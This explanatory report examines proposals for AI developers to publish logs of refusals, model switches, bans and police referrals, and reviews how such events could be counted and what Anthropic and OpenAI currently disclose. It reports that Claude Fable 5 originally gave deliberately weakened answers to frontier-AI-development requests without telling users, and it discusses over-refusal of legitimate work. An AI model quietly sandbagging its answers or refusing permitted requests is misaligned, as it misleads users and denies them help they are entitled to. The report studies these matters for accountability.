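# Public logs of AI refusals and interventions as an accountability mechanism

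## What refusals and interventions are, and what it would mean to publish them

The systems behind AI chatbots decline some requests, cut some answers short and pass some conversations to a weaker model. Company staff also warn or ban some users and occasionally report one to the police. Because the public sees very little of this, some researchers have proposed that AI developers publish records of these decisions, as totals or one by one, so that outsiders can check how developers apply their own rules. The proposal is modeled on the figures that social media companies have long published on the posts they remove.

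### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot to write a program that would secretly copy the messages on another person's phone. The user could be a security tester working under contract or a stalker, and the request would read the same either way.

A refusal is a decision by an AI system not to do all or part of what a user asked. Developers train models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's statement *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could enable violence, while still discussing violence for historical or educational purposes without the operational detail. A user may not notice a partial refusal if the answer is only slightly vaguer than the one the model could have given.

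A separate filter can also stop a request before the model responds. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) calls this "active" moderation, as opposed to the "passive" moderation that developers train into the model. Its example is Microsoft's Copilot, which in July 2024 answered an election question with "Looks like I can't respond to this topic" and a pointer to Bing search. The web page's code suggested that this reply came from a blocking layer Microsoft had added that May.

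It can be hard for outsiders to tell which mechanism produced a refusal, or whether it had anything to do with safety. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models by asking them to repeat texts. GPT-4.1 refused only in ordinary sentences, while GPT-5 also returned machine-readable flags or error codes, and DeepSeek's model returned an error code when prompted in Chinese. In 103 of its 166 first-round refusals, GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as the reason.

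An intervention is any safety step in a conversation other than a refusal. One kind is a filter that blocks the model's answer instead of acting on the user's request. The user may then get an error such as "Output blocked by content filtering policy", which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains in its help centre. Another kind is ending the chat. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reported that OpenAI is giving ChatGPT the ability to do this when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone. A third kind is a message that points the user towards help, a method OpenAI extended to child abuse in its November 2026 announcement, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

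The developer can also switch models mid-conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) check every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for offensive hacking, much of the biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier AI. The phone spyware would count as hacking. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable Opus model answers it, and the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that replied. The classifiers also read files, search results and the chatbot's memory, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch.

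Anthropic did not always show that notice. At first it had Fable 5 detect requests "targeting frontier LLM development" and give weaker answers without telling the user, which is a silent downgrade. Anthropic disclosed the policy in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) that Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible after an outcry in June 2026. Until then, users could learn from the system card that silent downgrades existed but could not tell whether they had received one.

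Account actions (warnings, suspensions and bans) affect more than a single conversation. At OpenAI, automated tools flag a conversation and trained staff read it in context. They may dismiss the flag, send the case for closer review or find a violation. For a serious violation, the company closes all the user's accounts and tries to stop new ones. It also uses milder penalties. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026) reports that people who seek child sexual abuse material from ChatGPT may be warned or temporarily suspended, and permanently removed if they persist.

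Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also covers holds on whole organisations, which include members whose own accounts are in good standing. The company's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes applying more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break the rules, until their violations stop or become rare. Users at both companies can appeal against a ban.

Now suppose the user writes about waiting outside the phone owner's flat with a knife. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, and the user need not have named a target, a means and a time. In its statement, OpenAI promises users an appeal against enforcement decisions but does not promise to tell them about a referral. Rijo recounts a case in which OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil's justice ministry. Police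 arrested the man over alleged plans to kill his son and attack officers. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If police had not arrested him, the referral would probably not have become public.

Apart from the people involved, the public mostly learns of cases that the developer chooses to publicize. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) covered OpenAI's announcement in February 2026 that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a cluster of accounts that the company had banned for promoting a fake think tank. Such cases are informative about abuse but are a poor guide to error, since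 a developer has little reason to publicize a case in which it banned the wrong person.

### Three forms of disclosure

A developer could disclose the spyware request in three quite different forms. The entries here are invented, and all concern the same event.

- An aggregate report gives totals for a period. "Hacking tools, January to June. Blocked requests: 41,200. Banned accounts: 3,100. Appeals: 390. Reversals: 45." The spyware request is one of the 41,200.
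- An itemised log has one entry for each decision. "14 March. Category: hacking tools. Detection: automated filter. Action: switch to weaker model. Notice to user: yes. Account: warning. Appeal: none."
- A restricted-access record adds the words of the conversation, the filter's score and the threshold on that day, the version of the policy in force and any reviewer's notes. Only regulators, auditors or approved researchers may read it.

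A reader can work out from the totals that 45 of 390 appeals succeeded, an overturn rate of about 12%. With the log, a reader could answer narrower questions, such as whether switches jumped on the day the company updated its filter. But someone would have to read the conversation itself to judge whether this particular user deserved the answer.

Each form has a precedent. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives half-yearly totals of bans, appeals and reversals. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to give a "statement of reasons" for moderation decisions, and the EU runs a public database of these statements. The Act also requires very large platforms to share data with outside researchers.

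### Private chats and public posts

Most social media posts are public, so a researcher can save a thousand posts on some subject, check a week later which have gone, and compare them with those that stayed up. Journalists can test a company's claims in a similar way. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that ProPublica's reporters repeatedly found discriminatory advertisements on Facebook after the company claimed to have removed them.

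Outsiders can't make this comparison for chats, because they see neither the refused request nor the similar requests that the model answered. Somebody may have kept a copy of a removed post, but a refused answer was never written, so there is no copy to inspect. A post also has an audience that can complain about its removal, while a chat usually has one reader, who may be the person the company suspects.

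Researchers get round this by sending their own prompts. Stanusch and colleagues put election questions to Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages, changing one element at a time (such as "EU election" for "US election") to see which words triggered a block. They found major inconsistencies between languages, which is evidence of uneven moderation obtained without the companies' cooperation. But because the researchers chose the prompts, the results cannot show how many ordinary users met the same blocks. The method also reveals little about warnings and bans unless the researchers' own accounts receive them.

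### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted AI companies to publish regular reports on harmful output. For each category, a company would explain how it defines and detects the harm and report how often the harm occurred during the reporting period. Where the harm breaks the terms of service, the company would describe its enforcement and analyse how well that works. It would also describe mitigations such as safety filters and analyse how well they work.

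Their broad idea of harm included users setting out to hurt others, users trusting a wrong answer about law or medicine, and output that nobody asked for, such as the sexualised portraits that the app Lensa made from women's selfies. The duty would fall on whoever runs the service, since the developer of an open model cannot see what people do with it on their own machines.

They conceded that reading every chat would cost too much, but a small sample is enough to estimate a frequency. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations in six months, and reviewers read 10,000 of them, drawn at random, and find 20 that break the rule on hacking tools. That is 0.2% of the sample, which implies about 200,000 such conversations overall. If the company's filters correctly caught 50,000, they missed roughly three in four. But with only 20 violations in the sample, the true total could plausibly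 be anywhere from about 120,000 to 310,000. A sample of this size would also almost certainly contain no examples of a harm that occurs once in a million chats.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that software could select conversations likely to contain harm, which people would then judge. This would help estimate rare harms, but the estimate would leave out any harm the software misses unless reviewers also sample the conversations it didn't select.

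They expected companies to resist because of the cost of experts and of covering many languages, the embarrassment and legal risk of bad figures, and the commercial value of usage data. They responded to the concern about embarrassment by saying that the purpose was to find out how well companies do. On commercial value, they argued that the market was already too concentrated and would benefit from wider access to the data. They said lawmakers should compel companies that would not act on their own.

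The proposal mainly concerns harm that safeguards fail to stop. A false refusal, in which a model refuses something the developer's policy allows, would appear in such a report only if the developer counted wrongful blocks when it assessed its filters.

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, a 2024 paper by Bommasani, Klyman, Narayanan, Kapoor and others, set out a much wider scheme. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build products such as chatbots.) The paper credited social media transparency reports with gathering information in one place, structuring it clearly and, in the better cases, explaining the context. It criticized them because each platform chose its own metrics and often left the method unclear. It therefore proposed a uniform list of 100 items, drawn up by someone other than the companies, with a stated method for the figures. A developer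 that withheld an item would keep the field in the report and, where possible, explain why it was blank.

A handful of the 100 items relate to refusals and bans, while most concern other matters, such as training data and energy use. The relevant items cover the usage policy and its enforcement, how often users violate it, how accurately the developer detects violations, and whether users are told about decisions and can appeal them. The paper also distinguishes detected violations from total violations and recommends random sampling to measure the difference.

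The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by many of the same researchers, gave the scheme a trial. In 2024 its team asked companies to submit reports on all 100 indicators, and 14 did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven companies agreed to do so for the next edition, and that the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. Some of that fall is probably due to a harder test, because 55 of the indicators were new and the team had made others stricter. Some of it is real, because a few companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. The team also replaced the indicators on justification and appeals with others, including one on whether the developer publishes enforcement statistics.

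### The case for publication and the case against

Developers already make claims that auditors could test against records. OpenAI's policy allows neutral questions about violence, and an auditor could check whether ChatGPT answers them by examining a sample of refused conversations. Auditors could also use records to measure over-blocking. Anthropic calls the safeguards on its Fable models "intentionally broad" and advises against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research. It also charges for some blocked requests and not others, based partly on which categories have the lowest false-positive rates. Anthropic must therefore have some estimate of those rates, but its help page includes no figures.

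Publication might also help the users affected. Someone who appeals a ban today can argue only from their own case. If a log entry included the rule applied and the kind of detection used, they would have something specific to dispute, and with a log of similar cases they could argue that the company had treated others more leniently. A user who is silently downgraded is even worse off, because they don't know there is anything to appeal.

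Privacy is the most immediate objection. People ask chatbots about their illnesses and divorces, and Bommasani and colleagues note that social media companies generally release only high-level totals because reports on individual incidents could compromise users' privacy. Removing the text does not fully solve this, because in the spyware case a suspicious former partner might still recognise the entry from its date and category.

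Records can also help abusers, since a detailed log of what the filter stopped shows roughly where its limits lie. Anthropic defended its silent downgrade on related grounds in the statement that Willison reproduced. It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and produce few false positives. Anthropic has since dropped the secrecy, but it still worries about probing and gives that as its reason for charging for some of the requests it blocks.

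Published numbers can also mislead. Platforms have had wide discretion over what they measure, and critics cited by Bommasani and colleagues regard some of the resulting reports as marketing that outsiders cannot verify. Rijo pointed out that OpenAI reported more than 200 police referrals in one quarter without giving an earlier quarter for comparison, the number of users involved, or the number of arrests that followed. A higher count next time could mean that more people are planning violence, or only that the filter has become more sensitive.

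## Deciding which events to count

Suppose the user sends the spyware request to Claude Fable 5. A classifier flags it, and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The app then stays on Opus, which also handles the user's next nine messages. The user switches back to Fable 5 and sends an eleventh message. The classifier flags that one too because the original request is still part of the conversation, a problem Anthropic warns users about. This time, Opus declines in its own words.

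Anthropic could truthfully report this as one refusal, two flagged messages, eleven messages handled by a weaker model, or one affected conversation. Someone who saw only the total could not tell which of these Anthropic had counted.

### Messages, conversations and accounts

Counting messages gives a lot of weight to persistent people. A user who rewords a forbidden request fifty times adds fifty refusals, so a busy week for a few such users could look like a stricter filter. Counting accounts avoids this, but a person the filter stopped once by mistake counts the same as a person it stops every day. Counting conversations is a compromise, though one may have two messages and another two hundred. The account is the obvious unit for bans, but the categories still need defining, since OpenAI's figures count warnings as suspensions.

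The reported rate also depends on the denominator. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. If the average session had 20 requests and each affected session had one flag, 5% of sessions would be 0.25% of requests. Both figures would be accurate, but the per-session figure would make interventions seem twenty times as common.

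Automatic retries complicate the count further. Other companies' software sends requests to Claude through Anthropic's API. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who use the API, a programmer can name up to three substitute models for the API to try in order when the first model's classifiers block a request. If the classifiers block all four attempts, the user sees one refusal but the response lists four attempts.

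The API also records which substitute answered and, for about an hour, sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model. The responses to those requests show no refusal because no model declined them, so a tally of refusals would stop rising after the first message even though the user was still getting the weaker model.

### Blocks by filters and refusals by models

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three ways in which the API can turn down a request. If a classifier blocks the request, the response has a field marked "refusal". If the input fails a validation check, the API returns an error code. If Claude itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. A company that counted only the marked field would miss every refusal that Claude wrote, and one that counted only errors would miss the classifier blocks, which the API returns as successful responses.

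Anthropic's documents are not fully consistent about which events carry the "refusal" marker. One of its billing guides applies the marker to both classifier blocks and the model's own refusals. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), relabels the marker as "content_filter", according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. Two analysts could therefore use the same name for different events, or count the same field under different names.

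What happens to a flagged prompt also depends on the product. Anthropic's apps normally switch to another model, while the API returns a refusal unless the programmer has set up a substitute. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the trouble this caused for people testing Fable 5. Testers using the API could score a blocked task as a failure or let Opus 4.8 retry it. Testers using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, got an answer whether or not a task was blocked, and had to search a separate log to find out which ones Opus had done. Anthropic would face the same difficulty if it published one refusal total for all its products, because the total would depend partly on how many customers used the API without a substitute.

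### Partial answers and safer help

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the 3,200 responses by whether they actually complied. They disregarded stated refusals because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway. The models complied fully in 17% of cases, complied partially in 4% and did not comply in 77%. A filter blocked the request in the remaining 2%.

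About 39% of the non-compliant responses gave the user some substantive, safer help instead of what they had asked for. In the spyware case, this might be advice on securing one's own phone. If such answers do not count as refusals, the refusal rate falls from 77% to roughly 47%. If partial answers and filter blocks do count, it rises to 83%. The rates are high because the researchers chose harmful prompts, but the same choice of definition arises in ordinary traffic. A developer that trained its models to redirect users instead of refusing flatly could report a large fall in refusals while withholding just as much.

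Claims of inability are another borderline case. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) defines a refusal as declining the central request, openly or implicitly, and excludes answers that report the request is impossible. Li and colleagues include answers that claim a lack of ability. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, study a still wider range, including requests for missing information alongside safety refusals. The choice can greatly affect the count. Most of GPT-4.1's refusals in the text-repetition test described earlier cited the length of the text, so a count of safety refusals should probably exclude them.

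### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the silent downgrade described earlier applied only to requests for help building frontier language models. Fable 5 wrote those weakened answers itself, while other flagged requests went openly to Opus 4.8.

Willison (2026) quoted the system card's original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. The passage listed three methods: changing the prompt the model receives, adding "steering vectors" (numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

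That average is a poor guide to how often the organisations concerned were affected. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, about three in ten of their requests would have received a weakened answer. AI laboratories probably send more than their share of traffic, which would lower the proportion, but it could still be far above 0.03%.

The passage was in a 319-page document, and researchers found it within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. By 10 June Anthropic had told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson said the company had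 "made the wrong tradeoff". The 11 June changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that these requests now trigger a switch to an Opus model, as the others do.

A log of visible refusals would have contained none of the weakened answers, because the users got replies. Figures on appeals would have missed them too, as would a log of model switches, since no switch took place. Even a reviewer reading one of the conversations would probably have marked it as ordinary compliance, unless they could compare the reply with what the unmodified model would have written.

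The remaining evidence was in whatever record Anthropic kept of the safeguard acting on a request. A count meant to include silent downgrades therefore has to include each time a safeguard acts, whatever the user then sees. A count of visible interventions alone can mislead. When Anthropic ended the practice, visible interventions on these requests would have risen from zero, and a reader might have concluded that the company was becoming stricter when it was becoming more open.

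### Counting with an automated judge

If Claude's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, counting them requires examining the responses. Usually a second AI model, called a judge, labels a random sample, and people label a smaller set to check how often the judge is right. A cheaper method is to search for phrases such as "I can't help with that".

Joad and colleagues compared both methods with human labels on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look unsafe. The three human annotators all agreed on 401 of the 450 responses. On those, phrase searching matched the human label 90.0% of the time, and WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals, matched it 96.3% of the time. On all 450, WildGuard matched the majority human label 89.5% of the time.

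The difference comes from responses that people also found hard to classify. One prompt asked how to "annihilate the bed bugs in my house". The model replied that, as an AI, it couldn't give specific pest control advice, but then offered general information. WildGuard classified this as a refusal, and the annotators were split. A written rule on how to classify partial help might resolve such a case, but a more accurate judge would not.

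*Refusal-Gated Decoding* used a panel of three judges that decided by majority. The panel agreed with the majority of human annotators on 45 of 50 responses. In each of the other five, the panel labeled the response a refusal when most annotators did not, so on this evidence the panel would overcount refusals.

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label responses using a detailed codebook. It agreed with the human labels on 95 of 100 responses about whether the model had complied, but on only 83% of refusals about whether they included substantive safer help. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.86 for the first question and 0.61 for the second. As described above, the second distinction moved the refusal rate from 77% to 47%. GPT-5.5 also refused to label about 0.5% of the full set of responses, presumably because of their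 content.

Refusals made up 77 of the 100 test responses on which Li and colleagues checked their judge. Refusals are likely to be much rarer in ordinary traffic, so mislabeling ordinary answers would distort the count far more. A judge that mislabels 5% of ordinary answers as refusals would produce a 5% refusal rate for a model that never refused.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The paper applies it to judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, but the arithmetic is the same for refusals. The correction requires two numbers: sensitivity, the share of real refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and specificity, the share of other responses that it does not label as refusals.

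The judge's flags are a mixture of real refusals it caught and ordinary answers it mislabelled:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and flags 2% of a developer's responses as refusals. The true refusal rate is (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.1%. In a sample of 100,000 responses, the judge would flag 2,000, of which about 1,010 would be real refusals and 990 would be ordinary answers. It would miss about 110 other refusals. Only about half the flagged responses are refusals, despite the high specificity, because ordinary answers far outnumber refusals.

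Lee and colleagues show that an uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. With this judge, the crossover is at about 9%, so a developer whose model refuses less often than that would overstate its refusals by publishing the raw figure.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. If the specificity were 98% instead of 99%, the judge's mistakes alone would account for every flag, and the corrected rate would be zero. If the developer had measured the 99% on 1,000 responses that people had labelled as non-refusals, sampling error would leave the specificity somewhere between roughly 98.4% and 99.6%, and the true refusal rate between about 0.4% and 1.8%. Lee and colleagues advise putting the hand-labelling effort where it narrows this range most, which here means labelling almost only ordinary answers. The 50 or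 100 labels in the studies above would be far too few.

Estimates of a judge's accuracy can also go out of date. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against reusing one estimate for different models, because the judge may classify one model's responses more accurately than another's. Suppose the developer releases a new model that adds more caveats to its answers, and the judge's specificity on it drops to 98.5%. If the true refusal rate stays at 1.1%, the judge now flags about 2.5% of responses. Correcting with the old specificity of 99% gives a refusal rate of 1.7%, so the developer would report that refusals had risen by half when they hadn't changed. In some conditions, the error is large enough to reverse a comparison between two models.

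### Over-refusal tests

An over-refusal test measures false refusals more directly, by sending a model prompts it should answer and reporting the share it refuses. Fable 5's system card describes one such test, with harmless prompts on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them through the API without a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer) and 0.49%, about fifty times the share, under the conditions of the claude.ai app.

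Even the higher figure seems too low to fit Anthropic's statements at launch. The company said that the new classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests and that Fable 5 would hand most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. But Anthropic ran the test with model switching active and counted only prompts that the model "declined to engage with", so it probably didn't count harmless questions that Opus answered. If so, the test measures how often a biologist would get no answer at all, but not how often they would be denied an answer from Fable.

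The system card also reports that 96.94% of Fable 5's responses to harmful prompts through the API were harmless. A response counts as harmless if it didn't facilitate the harm, so this figure covers safe redirections as well as refusals and isn't a refusal rate either.

Results also depend on the subject. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model on harmless requests. But in Anthropic's tests of hacking-related requests in Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also refused more of the legitimate ones. Security researchers affected by a change like that might not see it in an average over many subjects.

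Counting false refusals also requires someone to decide which prompts deserve an answer. XSTest uses the judgment of the people who wrote the test. If a false refusal is instead one that breaks the developer's own policy, the same refusal can be classified differently from model to model. Anthropic launched Opus 5 with the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Blocking that work would have been a false refusal on Opus 5 and correct enforcement on Fable 5.

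### The minimum definitions

Proposed standard record formats would settle some of these choices for every developer at once, and fixed definitions would make deliberate relabelling easier to notice. Without a common standard, a developer that publishes a refusal count would have to state at least the following alongside it:

- whether an event enters the count when a safeguard acts or only when the user sees a result, and whether silent downgrades are included;
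- the unit, the matching denominator and the products covered;
- how the count treats retries, chains of substitute models, and later messages that go straight to a weaker model;
- whether partial answers, safer alternatives, requests for clarification and claims of inability count as refusals;
- separate totals for filter blocks, model switches and refusals written by the model;
- for any figure from a judge, the size of the sample and how the developer drew it, the raw and corrected rates, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity on that particular model, with the number of hand labels behind each;
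- for any false-refusal rate, the prompts or traffic tested and the version of the policy that decided which requests deserved an answer.

Under those definitions, the spyware conversation would appear as two classifier flags, one refusal written by Opus and eleven messages handled by a weaker model, all from one account.

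## What AI developers publish now

Anthropic and OpenAI both report on some of the accounts they act against and on material they pass to the authorities, but their regular reports largely omit their models' refusals. If Anthropic had banned the user in the spyware case, the ban would have added one to a total the company publishes every six months, but nothing else in that conversation would have appeared in those totals.

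### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic's figures begin with the second half of 2024. The company published that first set in late February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and has posted each later set within six weeks of the end of the period it covers.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturns | Child-safety reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 421 items |
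| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 613 items |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 5,005 items |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 15,079 reports |

The last column shows the reports Anthropic sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that reviews them and passes them to law enforcement.

Anthropic doesn't break down its ban totals by reason, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 11.4 million accounts were banned for writing hacking tools, how many for running scams and how many only for logging in from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The figures don't separate the chat app from the API, or one country from another. They also leave out warnings and suspensions, although Anthropic lists both as penalties on the same page. The figures don't include the total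 number of accounts, so the share banned could be one in ten or one in a thousand. It is also unclear whether the 42,000 overturned bans all came from the 398,000 appeals of the same six months or include older cases.

In the first half of 2026, bans and appeals both rose to nearly eight times their previous level, and overturns to about 25 times. Anthropic (2026) gives no explanation. The company may now ban people on more grounds, but the wider wording in its reports can't explain the jump alone, because it came first. Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may use Claude for. The next edition, Anthropic (2026), added the terms of service and the policy on supported regions. These could apply to a great many accounts that had done nothing harmful. That edition reported on the second half of 2025, when Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts.

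The attempts to copy Claude that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would account for only about 0.2% of its bans in the first half of the year, even if it banned every account involved during those months. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers on an industrial scale and improve their own models, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026). The remaining explanations are growth in Claude's use, mass registration of fake accounts, tougher enforcement of the regional limits, or some mixture of these. Readers could probably tell which if Anthropic published the number of bans for each reason.

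Anthropic gives more detail about child safety. In early 2025 it relied on hash matching, which compares each uploaded image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. By the following edition it had added classifiers, which can also recognise uncatalogued images, and the number of items had risen from 613 to 5,005. For the first half of 2026 it listed 12,614 reports from hash matching, 2,018 from the classifier for new images, and 193 on other matters such as grooming and trafficking. These add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the stated total of 15,079, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

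Anthropic also switched from counting items to counting reports, so the apparent tripling since late 2025 compares different units. The new classifier is probably not the main cause of the longer-term rise, because hash matching, the only method Anthropic described in early 2025, produced more than four-fifths of the 2026 reports.

### OpenAI's child-safety reports and government requests

OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The number of reports doesn't equal the number of offenders or images, because OpenAI says it may send several reports about one user or file, and a single report may contain several files. OpenAI also sends supplements in the worst cases, such as ongoing abuse of a child. The 126,597 reports contained 126,226 items in total, so at least 371 reports contained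 none.

OpenAI made about eight times as many reports as Anthropic in the same six months. The difference is weak evidence of which company is stricter, because ChatGPT has far more users and OpenAI's products also generate images and video.

The same page reports the number of requests for user data that OpenAI receives from governments. Non-content requests, such as subpoenas, cover details like a user's name, email address and payments. Content requests, such as search warrants, cover the model's inputs and outputs. In an emergency, police can request data that might prevent a death or serious injury.

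| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Data disclosed | Accounts affected | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

For 2025, OpenAI reports the outcomes of data requests as well as their number, which makes these figures more useful than a bare total of bans. The company disclosed data in response to most search warrants and similar orders but to only one of ten emergency requests. The table leaves out US national security requests, which the government allows companies to report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249, so the actual number could be anywhere from none to 249.

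In all these cases, a government approached the company. The table does not cover referrals that OpenAI makes to the police on its own initiative, although it would cover a warrant that the police may bring later. The *Trust & transparency* page also gives no worldwide total of banned accounts to compare with Anthropic's 11.4 million.

### Referrals to the police

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI published a statement, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, which included the figure mentioned earlier of more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September. OpenAI also promised a regular report on violence prevention. Rijo notes that OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its view that referrals disrupt violent plots. One concerned the Brazilian farmer, who spent 54 days in custody before the authorities released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to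 stay away from his son. The other concerned a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. OpenAI picked both cases, so they are weak evidence of how the other referrals turned out.

The figure of 200 also covers only the last step of OpenAI's review of flagged conversations. OpenAI said in April 2026 that staff first investigate a limited number of cases in more depth and rate the risk against structured criteria. The October statement gives no figures for the earlier steps, so outsiders can't tell how often staff investigated someone and decided against calling the police.

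One such decision became public after a shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated tools had flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 for graphic descriptions of gun violence. Several reviewers urged the company's leaders to alert local officials. The leaders decided against it and closed the account, but the shooter opened another. This case would look like successful enforcement in a published total of bans and would be missing from a total of referrals. It would appear only in a count of cases that OpenAI investigated closely and chose not to refer, though even that count could not establish whether calling the police would have prevented the attack.

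OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and a new one every six months after that. It has promised to explain how it trains its systems to detect and respond to such cases, and to include anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to any specific metric, such as referrals by country, banned accounts, chats ended or mistakes by its age-prediction system. The company could therefore keep its promise without publishing anything that makes the 200 easier to interpret.

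Some of the measures in the October statement would be much easier to count than others. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI may pause a user's account if ChatGPT ends several of that user's chats over violence. OpenAI can record each ended chat and each pause. But ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them, so a historian may get a vaguer answer than before. To count those answers, OpenAI would need to sample conversations and have a judge identify partial refusals, which would introduce errors.

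### Reports under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their content moderation, and these reports contain some more detailed figures. OpenAI has published reports for 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic has published one for May to December 2025. For 2025, both companies used the European Commission's standard spreadsheets. OpenAI's spreadsheets break down its decisions by type of violation, detection method and penalty. Anthropic's worldwide totals lack this breakdown, but the EU reports cover only the EU and, in Anthropic's case, only the parts of Claude.ai to which the Act applies.

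OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company sometimes warns users before taking further action, and that its spreadsheets list these warnings under suspension of the service. If a row showed 1,000 suspensions, readers couldn't tell how many users had lost access to ChatGPT and how many had only received a warning. The letter adds that OpenAI counts every action separately, so removing a user's content and closing their account over a single violation counts as two actions.

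OpenAI lists user complaints in a separate sheet, sorted by what the user alleged rather than what its reviewers found. If a user reports something as hate speech and OpenAI acts on it as harassment, the complaint stays under hate speech. It also stays there if the reviewers find nothing wrong, so the number of complaints is not a count of violations.

Even the response times can be misleading. For each broad category, OpenAI publishes the median of the subcategories' median times, without weighting them by the number of complaints. If a category had 1,000 complaints in one subcategory, with a median of one hour, and two in another, with a median of 99 hours, the published figure would be 50 hours, although nearly everyone would have waited far less.

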